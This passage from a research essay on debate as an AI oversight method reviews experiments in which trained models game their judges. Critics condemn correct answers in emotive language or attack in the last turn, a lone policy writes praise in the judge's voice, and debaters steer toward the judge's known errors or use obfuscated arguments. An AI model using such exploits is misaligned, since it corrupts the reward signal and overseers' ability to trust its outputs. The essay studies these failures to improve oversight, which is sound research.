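The critic had learned to condemn every proposal in strong, emotive language, calling it, for example, incomplete or below the standard of a proof. In the longer game, it would first agree that the proposal was correct, then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. When the team repeated the experiment with a copy of the Qwen model as judge, the same tendency appeared more slowly and less severely. Accuracy then hardly differed between the training methods, because this judge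 could recognize correct answers almost perfectly from the start.

This corresponds to the third row of the toy table. The critic lowers the score of every answer, including the true ones, so the judge rejects more correct proposals. With scores of 0.20 and 0.10, a majority vote would reject both answers, and an observer couldn't learn from it which is true. But the proposer learns from the difference between the scores, which can still favour the true answer. The training algorithm in this experiment subtracted the average reward of the proposers' eight attempts at the same problem from the reward for each attempt, so a general fall in acceptance cancelled out.

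The accuracy collapse in the Gemini runs without a word limit shows that this is unreliable. The critiques in those runs may have removed the difference between true and false answers, or even reversed it. The two roles also share one set of weights, so harmful behavior learned in the critic role might interfere with the proposer directly. The published results don't show which of these happened.

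The researchers present the Qwen experiment as an early illustration. The plotted results come from one random seed and one dataset. The researchers had put more effort into the debate prompts than into the lone policy's prompts, and had not tested what a fixed critic would achieve. The debate prompts also encouraged the debaters to seek the truth, and nobody had checked how much this contributed to the results.

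### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Brown-Cohen and Kenton emphasize that debate reduced reward hacking, while the other team found that the critic's hacking got worse during training. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with private reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Policy at the start | Solved somewhat under two thirds of the problems | Could already solve most of them |
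| Private reasoning | No stated limit | At most 768 tokens |
| Visible critiques | At most 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed accurate for much longer than with a lone policy | Rejected more and more correct answers |
| Proposer's accuracy | Rose and then stayed level | Rose |

The critic also speaks last in the main Gemini debates, so speaking last can't by itself explain the judge hacking. Critique length and judge strength are more likely reasons. A limit of 768 tokens allows a critique several times as long as the longest one in the Gemini runs. And when the Gemini team weakened its judge, the critic started to bluff and the judge's verdicts became less reliable, much as in the Qwen experiment.

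The rising accuracy in the Qwen experiment is harder to interpret. Brown-Cohen and Kenton think MATH was too easy for that model, which led the other team to restrict its reasoning. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to use the limited space better rather than learning new mathematics. A policy that can already solve most of the problems also has less to gain from convincing wrong answers. The Gemini experiment is the stronger test in this respect because its policy still had a lot to learn.

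Both experiments used problems with short solutions and definite answers, and in the Gemini experiment the critic learned to recognize wrong solutions when the team rewarded it for doing so. The situation in the last row of the toy table therefore probably rarely arose. The word limit also restricts the critic less on these problems than it could on others. A critic needs only a few sentences to point out that a boundary value is impossible, but might need many more to explain a subtle mistake in a long argument. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge this trade-off and want to find ways of balancing the game that leave the critic more room to explain its objections.

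## Does the protection come from training the opponent or from having one at all?

In the Gemini experiment, the critic learned alongside the proposer, so the main result doesn't show whether the judge needed a critic that learns or just a critic. Any language model can act as a critic if it is prompted to look for mistakes, and prompting takes much less compute than training. A frozen critic also can't learn to sway the judge with emphatic language, which was the main problem in both training experiments.

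But a frozen critic only turns one fixed judge into another. If it responds to answer a with critique c with probability κ(c | a), the proposer's expected reward is

J′(a) = Σ κ(c | a) · J(a, c)

If the critic κ is fixed, it and the judge together act as a single judge, J′, and the proposer's reward depends only on its answer, as it would with the original judge alone. J′ may be better informed than the original judge, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization finds the flaws in any fixed provider of reward, which would include J′. Training the critic changes κ, and therefore J′, in response to what the proposer does.

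Suppose the proposer can make two kinds of mistake, and an untrained critic exposes one kind 90% of the time and the other 20% of the time. If the critic is frozen, the proposer's wrong answers will drift towards the kind that usually goes unnoticed. Training the critic as well rewards it for getting better at exposing that kind as it becomes more common. If the critic learns to expose those mistakes 90% of the time too, the proposer gains nothing by switching to them. If it can't get better at exposing them, training it doesn't help.

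### A tree of possible debates

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, separated the effect of having an opponent from the effect of training one, without training any model. For each question, the group had a model write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took more than 52,000 model calls per question and cost about $500. A judge read each path through this tree and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The proposer's score was the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

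The group then applied best-of-n at each level, starting from the ends of the tree. The critic picks the most damaging of m critiques, and each solution's value is its average score against such a critic. The proposer picks the most valuable of n solutions. In a pool of N solutions, the one ranked r-th from the bottom is the winner with probability

(r/N)^n − ((r − 1)/N)^n

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws beats it, and the second is the chance that all of them are worse. With 50 solutions, best-of-10 picks the top one 18% of the time, versus 2% for a random draw. Changing n or m only changes these weights, so the group could vary how hard each side optimized without generating new debates.

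The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its private reasoning turned off to save money, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model. The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles about finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check). Sonnet could solve each question some of the time, but no more than 60% of the time. The critic was instructed never to concede that a solution was correct, so it was adversarial even before any optimization.

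### A critic helped, but optimizing it made little difference

Without a critic, picking the highest-scoring programs made the proposer win more often but give fewer correct answers. The same procedure raised accuracy on the grid puzzles by about 20 percentage points, so this judge's errors did more harm on some tasks than on others. Adding an unoptimized critic raised accuracy on the programming and Lean questions and made the proposer win less often. Using the most damaging of 10 critiques instead barely changed accuracy further on any of the three sets.

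A rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but lowered it on Lean, where the proposer also won more often. Giving the proposer more room to think helped more than debate on Lean, but less than debate on the other two sets. Arcadia Alignment thinks the Lean tasks depend more on long reasoning. The rebuttals may also have lowered accuracy on Lean because nobody in the debate could run the proof. The proposer had to defend its proof whether or not it was valid, and a weak judge can't easily tell whether a Lean command does what the proposer claims.

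The general pattern held for other debaters and judges, and for 30 questions chosen at random from those Sonnet sometimes got right. On the programming questions, letting the judge reason before deciding improved its accuracy when there was no critic but changed little else.

The averages don't show how results differed between questions. Optimizing the critic did help on five of the ten programming questions, because the strongest critiques gave a specific input on which the program failed. One question was about the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a network with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. In a weak critique, the critic tried the formula on several small networks but miscalculated and found no mismatch, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic used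 one of the same networks, with two arms of length 1, and stated that the true answer was 4 while the formula gave 6, and the proposer's score fell to zero.

But 4 is also wrong. This network is three points in a line, with the walk starting in the middle. The first step reaches one end, and getting from there to the other end takes 4 more steps on average, so the answer is 5. The critic was right that the formula fails, but it won with a false calculation that the judge didn't catch. On another question, optimizing the critic made the results worse. Even the best of 10 critiques couldn't give an input that broke the program, so choosing among them could only favor critiques that sounded damaging.

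A follow-up comment on the Arcadia Alignment results helps explain why the unoptimized critic did well. It considers two ways to use the judge's scores from 10 critiques of a solution, which are to average them or to keep only the lowest. Averaging improved accuracy a lot, and keeping the lowest added little beyond that, except on programming questions with rebuttals. If the judge's errors after different critiques are independent, averaging 10 scores cuts the typical error to about a third. The critic therefore helped mainly by producing many critiques whose scores could be averaged. The unoptimized critic in the main results had this advantage too, since each solution's value was an average over its whole pool of critiques.

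### What best-of-n can't show

Arcadia Alignment doesn't claim to have shown that optimizing the critic is useless. Mild optimization of the critic can hardly change which solutions rank highest, while strong optimization makes the estimates noisy because they depend on a handful of critiques. On programming questions with rebuttals, a stronger critic seemed to help slightly once the proposer was also well optimized, but the effect could have been noise. The group suspects that it didn't optimize the proposer enough, since even the best of 20 solutions is only about 2 nats from the original model by the usual formula. A better critic may become useful only once the proposer has started to exploit the untrained one.

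The most serious limit of best-of-n is that it treats every question separately. If an untrained model impersonates the judge in one solution out of 10,000, a pool of 50 solutions has a 0.5% chance of containing an example, so the experiment would almost certainly miss this exploit. Reinforcement learning could make the model do it regularly, as happened with the lone policy in the Gemini experiment. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), who ran the Qwen experiment, also note in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* that reinforcement learning can reach behaviour the original model almost never shows.

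Best-of-n also can't show a critic learning to recognize a new exploit or to condemn every solution. Arcadia Alignment hopes that the relationship between accuracy and win rate will carry over to reinforcement learning, because it reads Gao and colleagues' results as showing similar curves for both methods. But it says the correspondence is less clear with two players. The null result is better evidence about the beginning of training, when the proposer's solutions still resemble those of the untrained model, than about later training.

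### When an untrained critic has something to offer

A critic is useful only if it tells the judge something the judge doesn't already know. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and grid puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model wrote and criticized solutions, and the weaker one judged them. The critic was free to agree with the solution. The paper compared this setup with consultancy, where the proposer argues for its solution without an opponent.

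The judge's verdicts are scored by macro-F1, which gives correct and wrong answers equal weight. If 60.8% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts every answer is 60.8% accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.38. Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the pairs and had no clear effect for the other two. One of the three gains shrank to 7 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, the judge accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more correct ones.

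In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge usually checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize the critique instead of checking it. Among the correct verdicts that the team reviewed, one of these judges, gpt-oss-20b, did its own checking in 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. Because these two pairs lacked both a critic with an advantage and a judge that usually checked its claims, the experiment can't show which matters more.

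*When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same team, adds mathematics problems. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 when it reads only the solution, when it also reads one critique, and when both sides add rebuttals.

| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
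| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

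A single critique did about as well as a full debate, or better. Elasky and colleagues count debate as successful in five of the eight combinations, but they compare it with full consultancy. In mathematics, consultancy did worse than showing the judge the solution alone, because one-sided arguments made the judge agree too readily. A policy trained alone usually submits only a solution, so the solution alone is the better baseline here. Compared with that baseline, a critique clearly helped in only four of the eight combinations.

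One researcher objected in a comment that the setup used by Elasky and colleagues was a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, since the critic had no reason to attack correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debates are not adversarial. This is an advantage for studying what training adds, because their gains can't come from competition between debaters.

The gains may not last once the proposer is trained, though. On programming, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall (the share of cases it identifies correctly) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of this gap, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was often just following the critic. If so, a proposer in training mainly has to convince the critic, and a frozen critic can't adapt as the proposer learns. The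 team measured only verdicts on untrained models' solutions and cautions that better verdicts don't guarantee better policies.

### An opponent as a brake

In another 2026 experiment, researchers used the image game from the original debate proposal and added consultancy as a comparison. The judge saw only 4 of an image's 36 cells. In consultancy, an agent named a class, such as the digit 8, and chose all four cells. In debate, an opponent chose two of the four to make that class look less likely. The players were search programs with full access to the judge, so neither side had to learn.

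The researchers varied the players' strength with quantilizers. A quantilizer ranks its options and chooses at random from the top fraction q. With q = 1 the choice is completely random, and as q shrinks it approaches the best available move. A quantilizer picks any given option at most 1/q times as often as random choice would. If one in 10,000 sets of cells fools the judge, an agent with q = 1% will therefore pick such a set at most 1% of the time. This agent's KL divergence from random choice is log 100, or 4.6 nats.

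The frozen judge had learned to classify images from random cells. As the consultant grew stronger, the judge's accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points across six versions of three image collections. In debate, accuracy at full strength was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its starting level. At full strength, the judge was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

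However, no strength of debater beat that starting level by more than 2.9 points. At the starting level all the cells are random, and the agent names the class that the judge favors on average over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. Debate was therefore hardly better than averaging the judge's verdicts, much as in the follow-up to the Arcadia Alignment results. Making the opponent stronger than the agent improved the agent's answers only slightly. Even an opponent that chooses at random takes half the cells out of the agent's control, which may account for much of the protection.

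The complexity-theoretic argument for debate assumes that the judge's only weakness is limited computation, but the frozen judge also treats strategically chosen cells as if they were random. Training judges on the cells that the players actually chose largely removed debate's advantage. When the judge could also see the class the agent had named, consultancy reached 94.4% on handwritten digits and debate at most 94.1%. On a harder set of clothing images, the figures were 75.5% and 76.2%.

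The researchers conclude that the opponent mainly limits reward hacking by keeping the agent away from the rare sets of cells that fool a frozen judge. If debate had instead helped by letting a limited judge settle questions it couldn't otherwise check, its advantage should have persisted with trained judges.

This is fairly convincing for the image game but weaker evidence about debates in words. Four random cells often reveal what an image shows, but four random sentences from a book would rarely answer a question about it. The players also made no arguments, which are how a judge with little computing power could benefit from the debaters' work. Training a judge this way requires the true answers, which we don't have in the cases debate is meant for. Real judges will probably keep some errors, so limiting how much debaters can exploit them would still be valuable.

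### Why did frozen critics fail in the Gemini experiment?

Arcadia Alignment's results conflict with the preliminary runs in which Brown-Cohen and Kenton found a frozen critic no better than none. The Gemini team describes those runs in one sentence and gives no figures. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement:

- **Optimization.** The Gemini proposer went through full reinforcement learning and could develop habits that worked on many questions. Best-of-n could only choose among an untrained model's solutions.
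- **The critic's advantage.** Sonnet was stronger than the judges it faced. The Gemini policy started out slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems, so a frozen critic of similar ability might have had little to tell the judge.
- **Instructions and length.** Arcadia's critic wrote up to three paragraphs and was not allowed to concede. The main Gemini runs kept critiques short, and their default instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions. A frozen critic with those instructions would have kept conceding, which the trained one often did only at first.
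- **The task.** A single failing input refutes a program. The Gemini judge had to rule on the final answer, so after a critic exposed a flaw in the reasoning, the judge might still have to solve the problem itself.
- **Averaging.** Arcadia scored each solution against a pool of critiques. In the Gemini training games, each solution usually met a single critique, which makes the reward noisier.
- **Shared weights.** One Gemini model played both roles, so practice at finding mistakes may also have made it a better proposer. A frozen critic removes that practice along with the adapting opponent.

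The difference in optimization seems the most important, because a fixed critic should be most vulnerable there. But if weak critics or the loss of shared practice caused the failure, we can learn little from it about whether the opponent has to adapt.

Another result from the Gemini experiment suggests that training a critic has limited value when the judge is noisy or hard to persuade. With the proposer frozen, a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. It did much better when it only had to classify solutions. In matches between earlier and later versions, the critic seemed to stop improving early, yet the proposer's accuracy held up. It might therefore be enough to train a critic for a while and then freeze it. However, the matches only paired versions from nearby points in training, so they could miss a critic that kept adapting to new exploits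 without becoming stronger overall.

Wells and colleagues say that evidence in favour of static critics "pushes against the importance of adversarial training", and they want to add such a critic as a baseline. A fair test would train the proposer by reinforcement learning against a capable static critic and, separately, against a copy of that critic that keeps learning. The critic would need its own weights in both runs, and the length limits and learning rates would have to match. If accuracy eventually fell only with the static critic, the judge would need an opponent that adapts. If accuracy stayed level in both runs, a capable static critic would be enough, at least for that task and amount of training.

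## Can a judge that asks for subclaims still be exploited?

In the training experiments so far, the judge read a complete solution before giving a verdict. In many designs for debate, including the prime-counting game of Irving and colleagues, the judge rules on one small claim at the end of a chain of disputes. A confident tone or a neat layout may do little to make such a claim more convincing. But the judge never sees most of the argument, so a debater who influences which claim the judge sees has a new way to exploit it.

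### From an answer to one small claim

A recursive debate repeats the same few moves on smaller and smaller claims:

1. The proposer gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few subclaims that would together establish it.
2. The critic selects the subclaim that it thinks is false.
3. The proposer splits that subclaim into smaller ones, and the critic selects again.
4. Once the disputed claim is small enough, the judge decides whether it is true, and this settles the debate.

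(The judge or a fixed rule must also check that the subclaims really add up to the claim above them. Otherwise the proposer could support a false claim with true but irrelevant ones.)

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a proposer that submits a large change to a program. The critic says that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function through that input, the critic disputes the step that calls a software library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the version in use doesn't behave as documented. The judge only has to check the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

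When a judge scores a finished output, anything in the text can affect the score. In a recursive debate where each claim splits into ten subclaims, three levels deep, the full argument contains 1,000 small claims, and the judge rules on only one of them.

Cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues introduced to counter ambiguous wording, stops the proposer from adapting its story to the path the debate takes. With language models, the developer can save an exact copy of the proposer just after it makes a claim, and the critic can question this copy later. If the copy's reply conflicts with what the proposer now says, the critic can show the judge both. This commits the proposer to details throughout the argument without requiring it to write them out.

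### The case for asking small questions

In the Gemini experiment, a wrong solution to the secretary puzzle won partly because it contained praise written in the judge's voice. In a recursive debate, the critic could have selected the subclaim that letter 9 always comes next, and the judge would have considered only that subclaim. If the subclaims properly support each claim, a false answer has at least one false subclaim at every level, and the proposer has to discuss it once the critic selects it. When Brown-Cohen and Kenton made a policy number its steps without an opponent, nobody could single out a weak step.

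Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), trained models with a simpler version of this idea. A generator writes a text or a program. A critic then names one item that is probably wrong, such as a date in a biography or an input on which the program fails, and an outside validator checks it. If the item fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed. The objective looks like that of debate:

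max over a of min over c of R(a, c)

But R(a, c) only records whether output a passes check c, so the critic gains nothing from emphatic language or claims of catastrophic flaws.

In one task, the generator wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator checked their facts against Wikipedia. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on people who did not appear in training.

| Training | Share of facts correct | Checks used in training |
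|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | – |
| Reward from a learned reward model | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Checking facts that the critic selects | 0.889 | 76,800 |

Wu and colleagues also compared a frozen critic with one that keeps learning, the comparison that would help explain the conflicting debate results. With a smaller generator, both critics produced similar shares of correct facts (0.825 frozen, 0.817 learning). But the generator trained with the frozen critic achieved this partly by writing less. Its biographies averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 19.6 before training and 21.6 with the learning critic. On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%.

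These results support training the critic, although the gain in final quality was small. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the scores were 93.3% with the learning critic and 92.1% with the frozen one, a difference of two problems.

The method depends on the validator. When the validator's verdicts were replaced with random ones, the trained generator did slightly worse than the untrained one. Checks against Wikipedia and program tests are also much harder to manipulate than a judge who has to assess an argument. The critic must name a specific failing item. If it detects that an output is wrong but can't find such an item, the generator gets the full reward.

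### Steering towards the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge gets 1% of small claims wrong, and a debater can lead the debate to any of 100 of them. The chance that the judge is wrong about at least one is

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

A judge that is right about 99% of small claims could therefore get most such debates wrong. To keep the chance of getting a debate wrong to 5%, it could misjudge only about one small claim in 2,000.

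This calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that the debater knows where they are. The errors are probably not independent, since human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias*. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that existing methods, including debate, have no good way of combining correlated evidence. If the judge got each block of ten claims either all right or all wrong, the chance would fall from 63% to about 10%. But clustered errors may be easier to learn about. For example, a debater that discovers the judge is unreliable on statistics can steer many debates towards statistics.

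A debater that doesn't know where the judge's errors are will hit one with only 1% of the claims it picks. One that recognizes half of the errors when it sees them would find at least one among 100 claims 39% of the time. Training could improve this ability, since it rewards debaters whenever they end up on a claim that the judge gets wrong in their favour.

The 63% figure best fits a critic attacking a true answer, who can choose any of the 100 small claims and needs only one that the judge would wrongly reject. A proposer defending a false answer has less control, because a competent critic will choose a false small claim. The proposer therefore has to find an argument whose false claim the judge would wrongly accept. If it has ten ways of arguing, each with one false small claim, the chance that the judge would wrongly accept at least one of those claims is about 10%.

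Irving (2025), in *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight*, notes that testing the judge on ordinary questions may not reveal this problem, because trained debaters might mostly ask unusual questions from the small share that the judge gets wrong. He suggests letting the critic overrule the judge on a small fraction ε of questions. A saved copy of the critic is used to determine whether it would overrule a given question, so the critic can't decide case by case, and random samples are used to check that it doesn't overrule too often. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the proposer could then win only with an argument that would hold up even if any fraction ε of the judge's answers were wrong.

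One commenter asked how anybody could measure ε on questions without known answers. They also worried that all the answers relevant to one difficult question might make up less than ε of the total, which would let the critic overrule them all. Someone suggested in reply that developers raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work, then lower it a little. That would give developers a usable setting, but they still wouldn't know whether it is large enough to cover the judge's actual errors.

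### The critic has to know where to look

In a recursive debate, the judge doesn't have to read the whole argument because the critic is supposed to find the false part. If the argument is obfuscated, the critic can only guess where that part is, as in the RSA-2048 example, so the debate nearly always ends at a true claim, which even a more accurate judge would accept. Cross-examination doesn't help much either, because the saved copy of the proposer can't locate the flaw and has no incentive to contradict itself.

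*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a different kind of cross-examination, in which the critic makes up a similar question to which it secretly knows the answer, for instance by multiplying two primes, and puts it to a fresh copy of the proposer. If the copy can't answer, the proposer probably can't answer the subclaims in its own argument either. But the post gives a cryptographic problem for which producing a suitable question together with its answer is as hard as solving one. One reader objected that the copy could say it doesn't know. The reply conceded that this answer would count against the proposer only if the two questions were known to be about equally hard, and that nobody had found a workable way to express this condition.

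Another way to avoid obfuscation is to give up recursion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the proposer writes out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The critic can check every step, so it can find any flaw. It points to one wrong step, and the judge checks only that step, so the judge's workload doesn't grow with the length of the argument. The honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem with every step written out this way.

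The difficulty is the length of the written argument. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes another 1,000 to justify to a person. The full argument would then have a million steps. A recursive debate would need only about 2,000, because the proposer would justify only the step that the critic disputes.

Even a workload that doesn't grow can be enormous. Human answers vary, so one version of the protocol has the proposer predict how likely the judge is to say yes at each step. If the critic disputes a prediction, the judge answers that question many times to test it. According to the description in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the number of answers is

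192 · d² · log 100, where d is 150K rounded up

Here K measures how strongly errors in the predicted probabilities can affect the final answer. For K = 1, the judge would have to answer the question about 20 million times. Constants in proofs are often much larger than necessary, but no human judge could answer anywhere near that many times.

### Prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues keep the recursion but no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. The critic becomes an "estimator", which says how likely each claim is to be true. The proposer, which they call the prover, must show that these probabilities are wrong. After the estimator has given a probability for the proposer's answer, each round works as follows:

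1. The proposer says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
3. If these imply a different probability for the current claim, the proposer gains reward for having named the right direction and loses reward for having named the wrong one.
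4. The proposer chooses a subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge's answer replaces the estimator's new probabilities. The proposer also gets some reward at the start if its answer agrees with the estimator's first estimate.

Suppose the proposer offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. For simplicity, assume the judge decides the next subclaim directly. If the proposer bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. An obfuscated argument no longer benefits the proposer, because the estimator only has to be suitably uncertain to counter it.

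Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works more generally. For any fixed proposer, there is an estimator whose probabilities the proposer can't, on average, distinguish from the true answers. The estimator needs more computing power than the proposer, but not vastly more if each claim has only a few subclaims. The computation it needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per claim. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten.

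### Why the argument has to be stable

The same rules can put an honest proposer at a disadvantage. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the main claim depends on every one. A dishonest estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. Each probability is off by only 0.1, but together the estimates imply that the true main claim is certainly false. To the judge, this looks the same as the obfuscated case.

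The protocol therefore works for honest proposers only if their arguments are stable. A step of the argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ · ε

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. If the errors fall on a random quarter, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the majority is certain to disappear. The ratio of these two probabilities, 1 to 1/4, gives ρ = 4. For a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 1,000.

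An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which left an error in the main proof. The July 2026 version corrects the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) studies the same condition under its mathematical name, fractional block sensitivity.

With d levels of recursion, an honest proposer with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average. Against a good enough estimator, any proposer earns at most

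P(its answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where the estimator can make η smaller by using more computation. Frequent wrong answers therefore lower the proposer's reward. The size of this effect determines how much training is needed. With three subclaims per level and six levels, a critic that guesses finds a single flaw about once in 3^6 = 729 debates. If any two of the three subclaims are enough to support each claim and all three are true, then ρ is 1.5. The number of debates needed for a useful signal grows like 1.5^6, or about 11, ignoring constant factors.

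An honest proposer with no stable argument loses even when its answer is true, because the protocol can't be used to distinguish an honest but unstable argument from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that scientific claims based on a lot of noisy evidence might often be stable, and that debaters could give mathematical proofs to a computer to check. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) presented the protocol online. In a comment on it, Barnes said the technical work had impressed her, but she didn't think it should much change anyone's view on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down recursively.

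The theorem also does little to rule out steering. It assumes the judge's last-round answer is correct, and the proposer now chooses the debate's path. A proposer that knows where the judge errs could lead the debate there and bet on the error. The estimator might learn to predict the same errors, but then both sides would be forecasting the judge's opinion instead of the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems.

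The proof also doesn't show how to train the estimator. It constructs one by gradient descent, but each step requires the true answers. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not that reinforcement learning would find it.

### An attempt to train the protocol

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both debaters, starting each from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on long passages. Larger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) stood in for the human judge and decided the final subclaims by majority vote.

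They trained the estimator after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to these verdicts. They trained the proposer by reinforcement learning, updating it once for every five updates to the estimator. A full run of 100 iterations therefore included only about 20 updates to the proposer.

The results look more like a failure to learn than like the outcome Guan and Hou report in their abstract, where the debaters settled into degenerate strategies that either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The proposer's average reward was mostly negative, and its KL divergence from the original model hardly changed. Guan and Hou themselves say that a frozen proposer would probably have behaved much the same.

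Runs with 3- and 8-billion-parameter models also showed no clear improvement. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although it could see the passage.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and say that scale is not the only problem. Their experiment can't separate the effect of this mismatch from that of scale, because a proposer that can't split a claim sensibly isn't playing the game the theorem describes, and better models might be able to split claims well enough. They also kept the debates shallow and measured nothing related to obfuscation. Their results show that good incentives in theory don't guarantee a usable training signal, but they are very weak evidence about whether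 capable debaters would learn to obfuscate or whether this protocol would stop them.

### Letting the judge leave a debate undecided

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan to address obfuscation without recursion. The judge reads the entire debate and may leave it undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. A proposer could then not win just because the critic failed to find the flaw.

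Anthropic's reported experiments didn't include this option. Debaters based on Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a passage that the judge couldn't see, and the judge then chose an answer. Against a frozen judge, the debaters learned to begin the case for the wrong answer by conceding that the right one might look correct at first glance. This stylistic trick stopped being a problem once Anthropic trained the judge alongside the debaters, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. However, this training needed the true answers, as judge training did in the image game.

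Allowing undecided debates can deny an honest debater a win, because a long honest argument may also fail to convince the judge. It doesn't remove the incentive to obfuscate either. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and an undecided debate 0. A proposer that can find the true answer and defend it clearly should do so. But if it can't, an argument too tangled to settle scores 0, while one the critic refutes scores −1. A critic facing a true answer has the same reason to confuse the judge. The preliminary Gemini runs that allowed draws did no better than training without an opponent, although the published results don't show whether this incentive was the cause.

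## Is fooling a judge the same as winning with an obfuscated argument?

Trained policies have found many ways to get wrong answers past a judge, and trained critics have found ways to get right ones rejected. The fifth premise is more specific, because it requires these wins to come from obfuscation. A judge exploit works because the judge misreads what it sees. An obfuscated argument works because nobody shows the judge the flaw, and the judge may be reasoning perfectly well. (Researchers also use "obfuscation" for models that hide their reasoning from monitors, which is a different thing.)

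In the secretary puzzle from the Gemini experiment, the judge clearly misread the solution. The proposer assumed the secretary types letter 9 first after lunch. In the evaluation Brown-Cohen and Kenton reproduce, the judge described this solution as having letter 9 typed last, and approved it anyway. The problem and the solution contained everything the judge needed to reject the answer. In the RSA-2048 debate, by contrast, the judge is right about the claim it checks, and the false claim is in a branch it never sees.

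The theory of debate also treats fooling a judge and winning with an obfuscated argument as separate problems. *Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight* models the human judge as a function H that maps a question to a probability distribution over answers. The full argument is a computation M that calls H on its smallest claims. One assumption is that its result, M(H), is safe to rely on even though H is noisy and sometimes systematically wrong. A judge exploit can break that assumption. Obfuscation would remain a problem even if H never made a mistake, because the debaters might fail to reach the answer that M(H) would give.

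### Three tests

Three questions help to tell the two apart in a particular debate:

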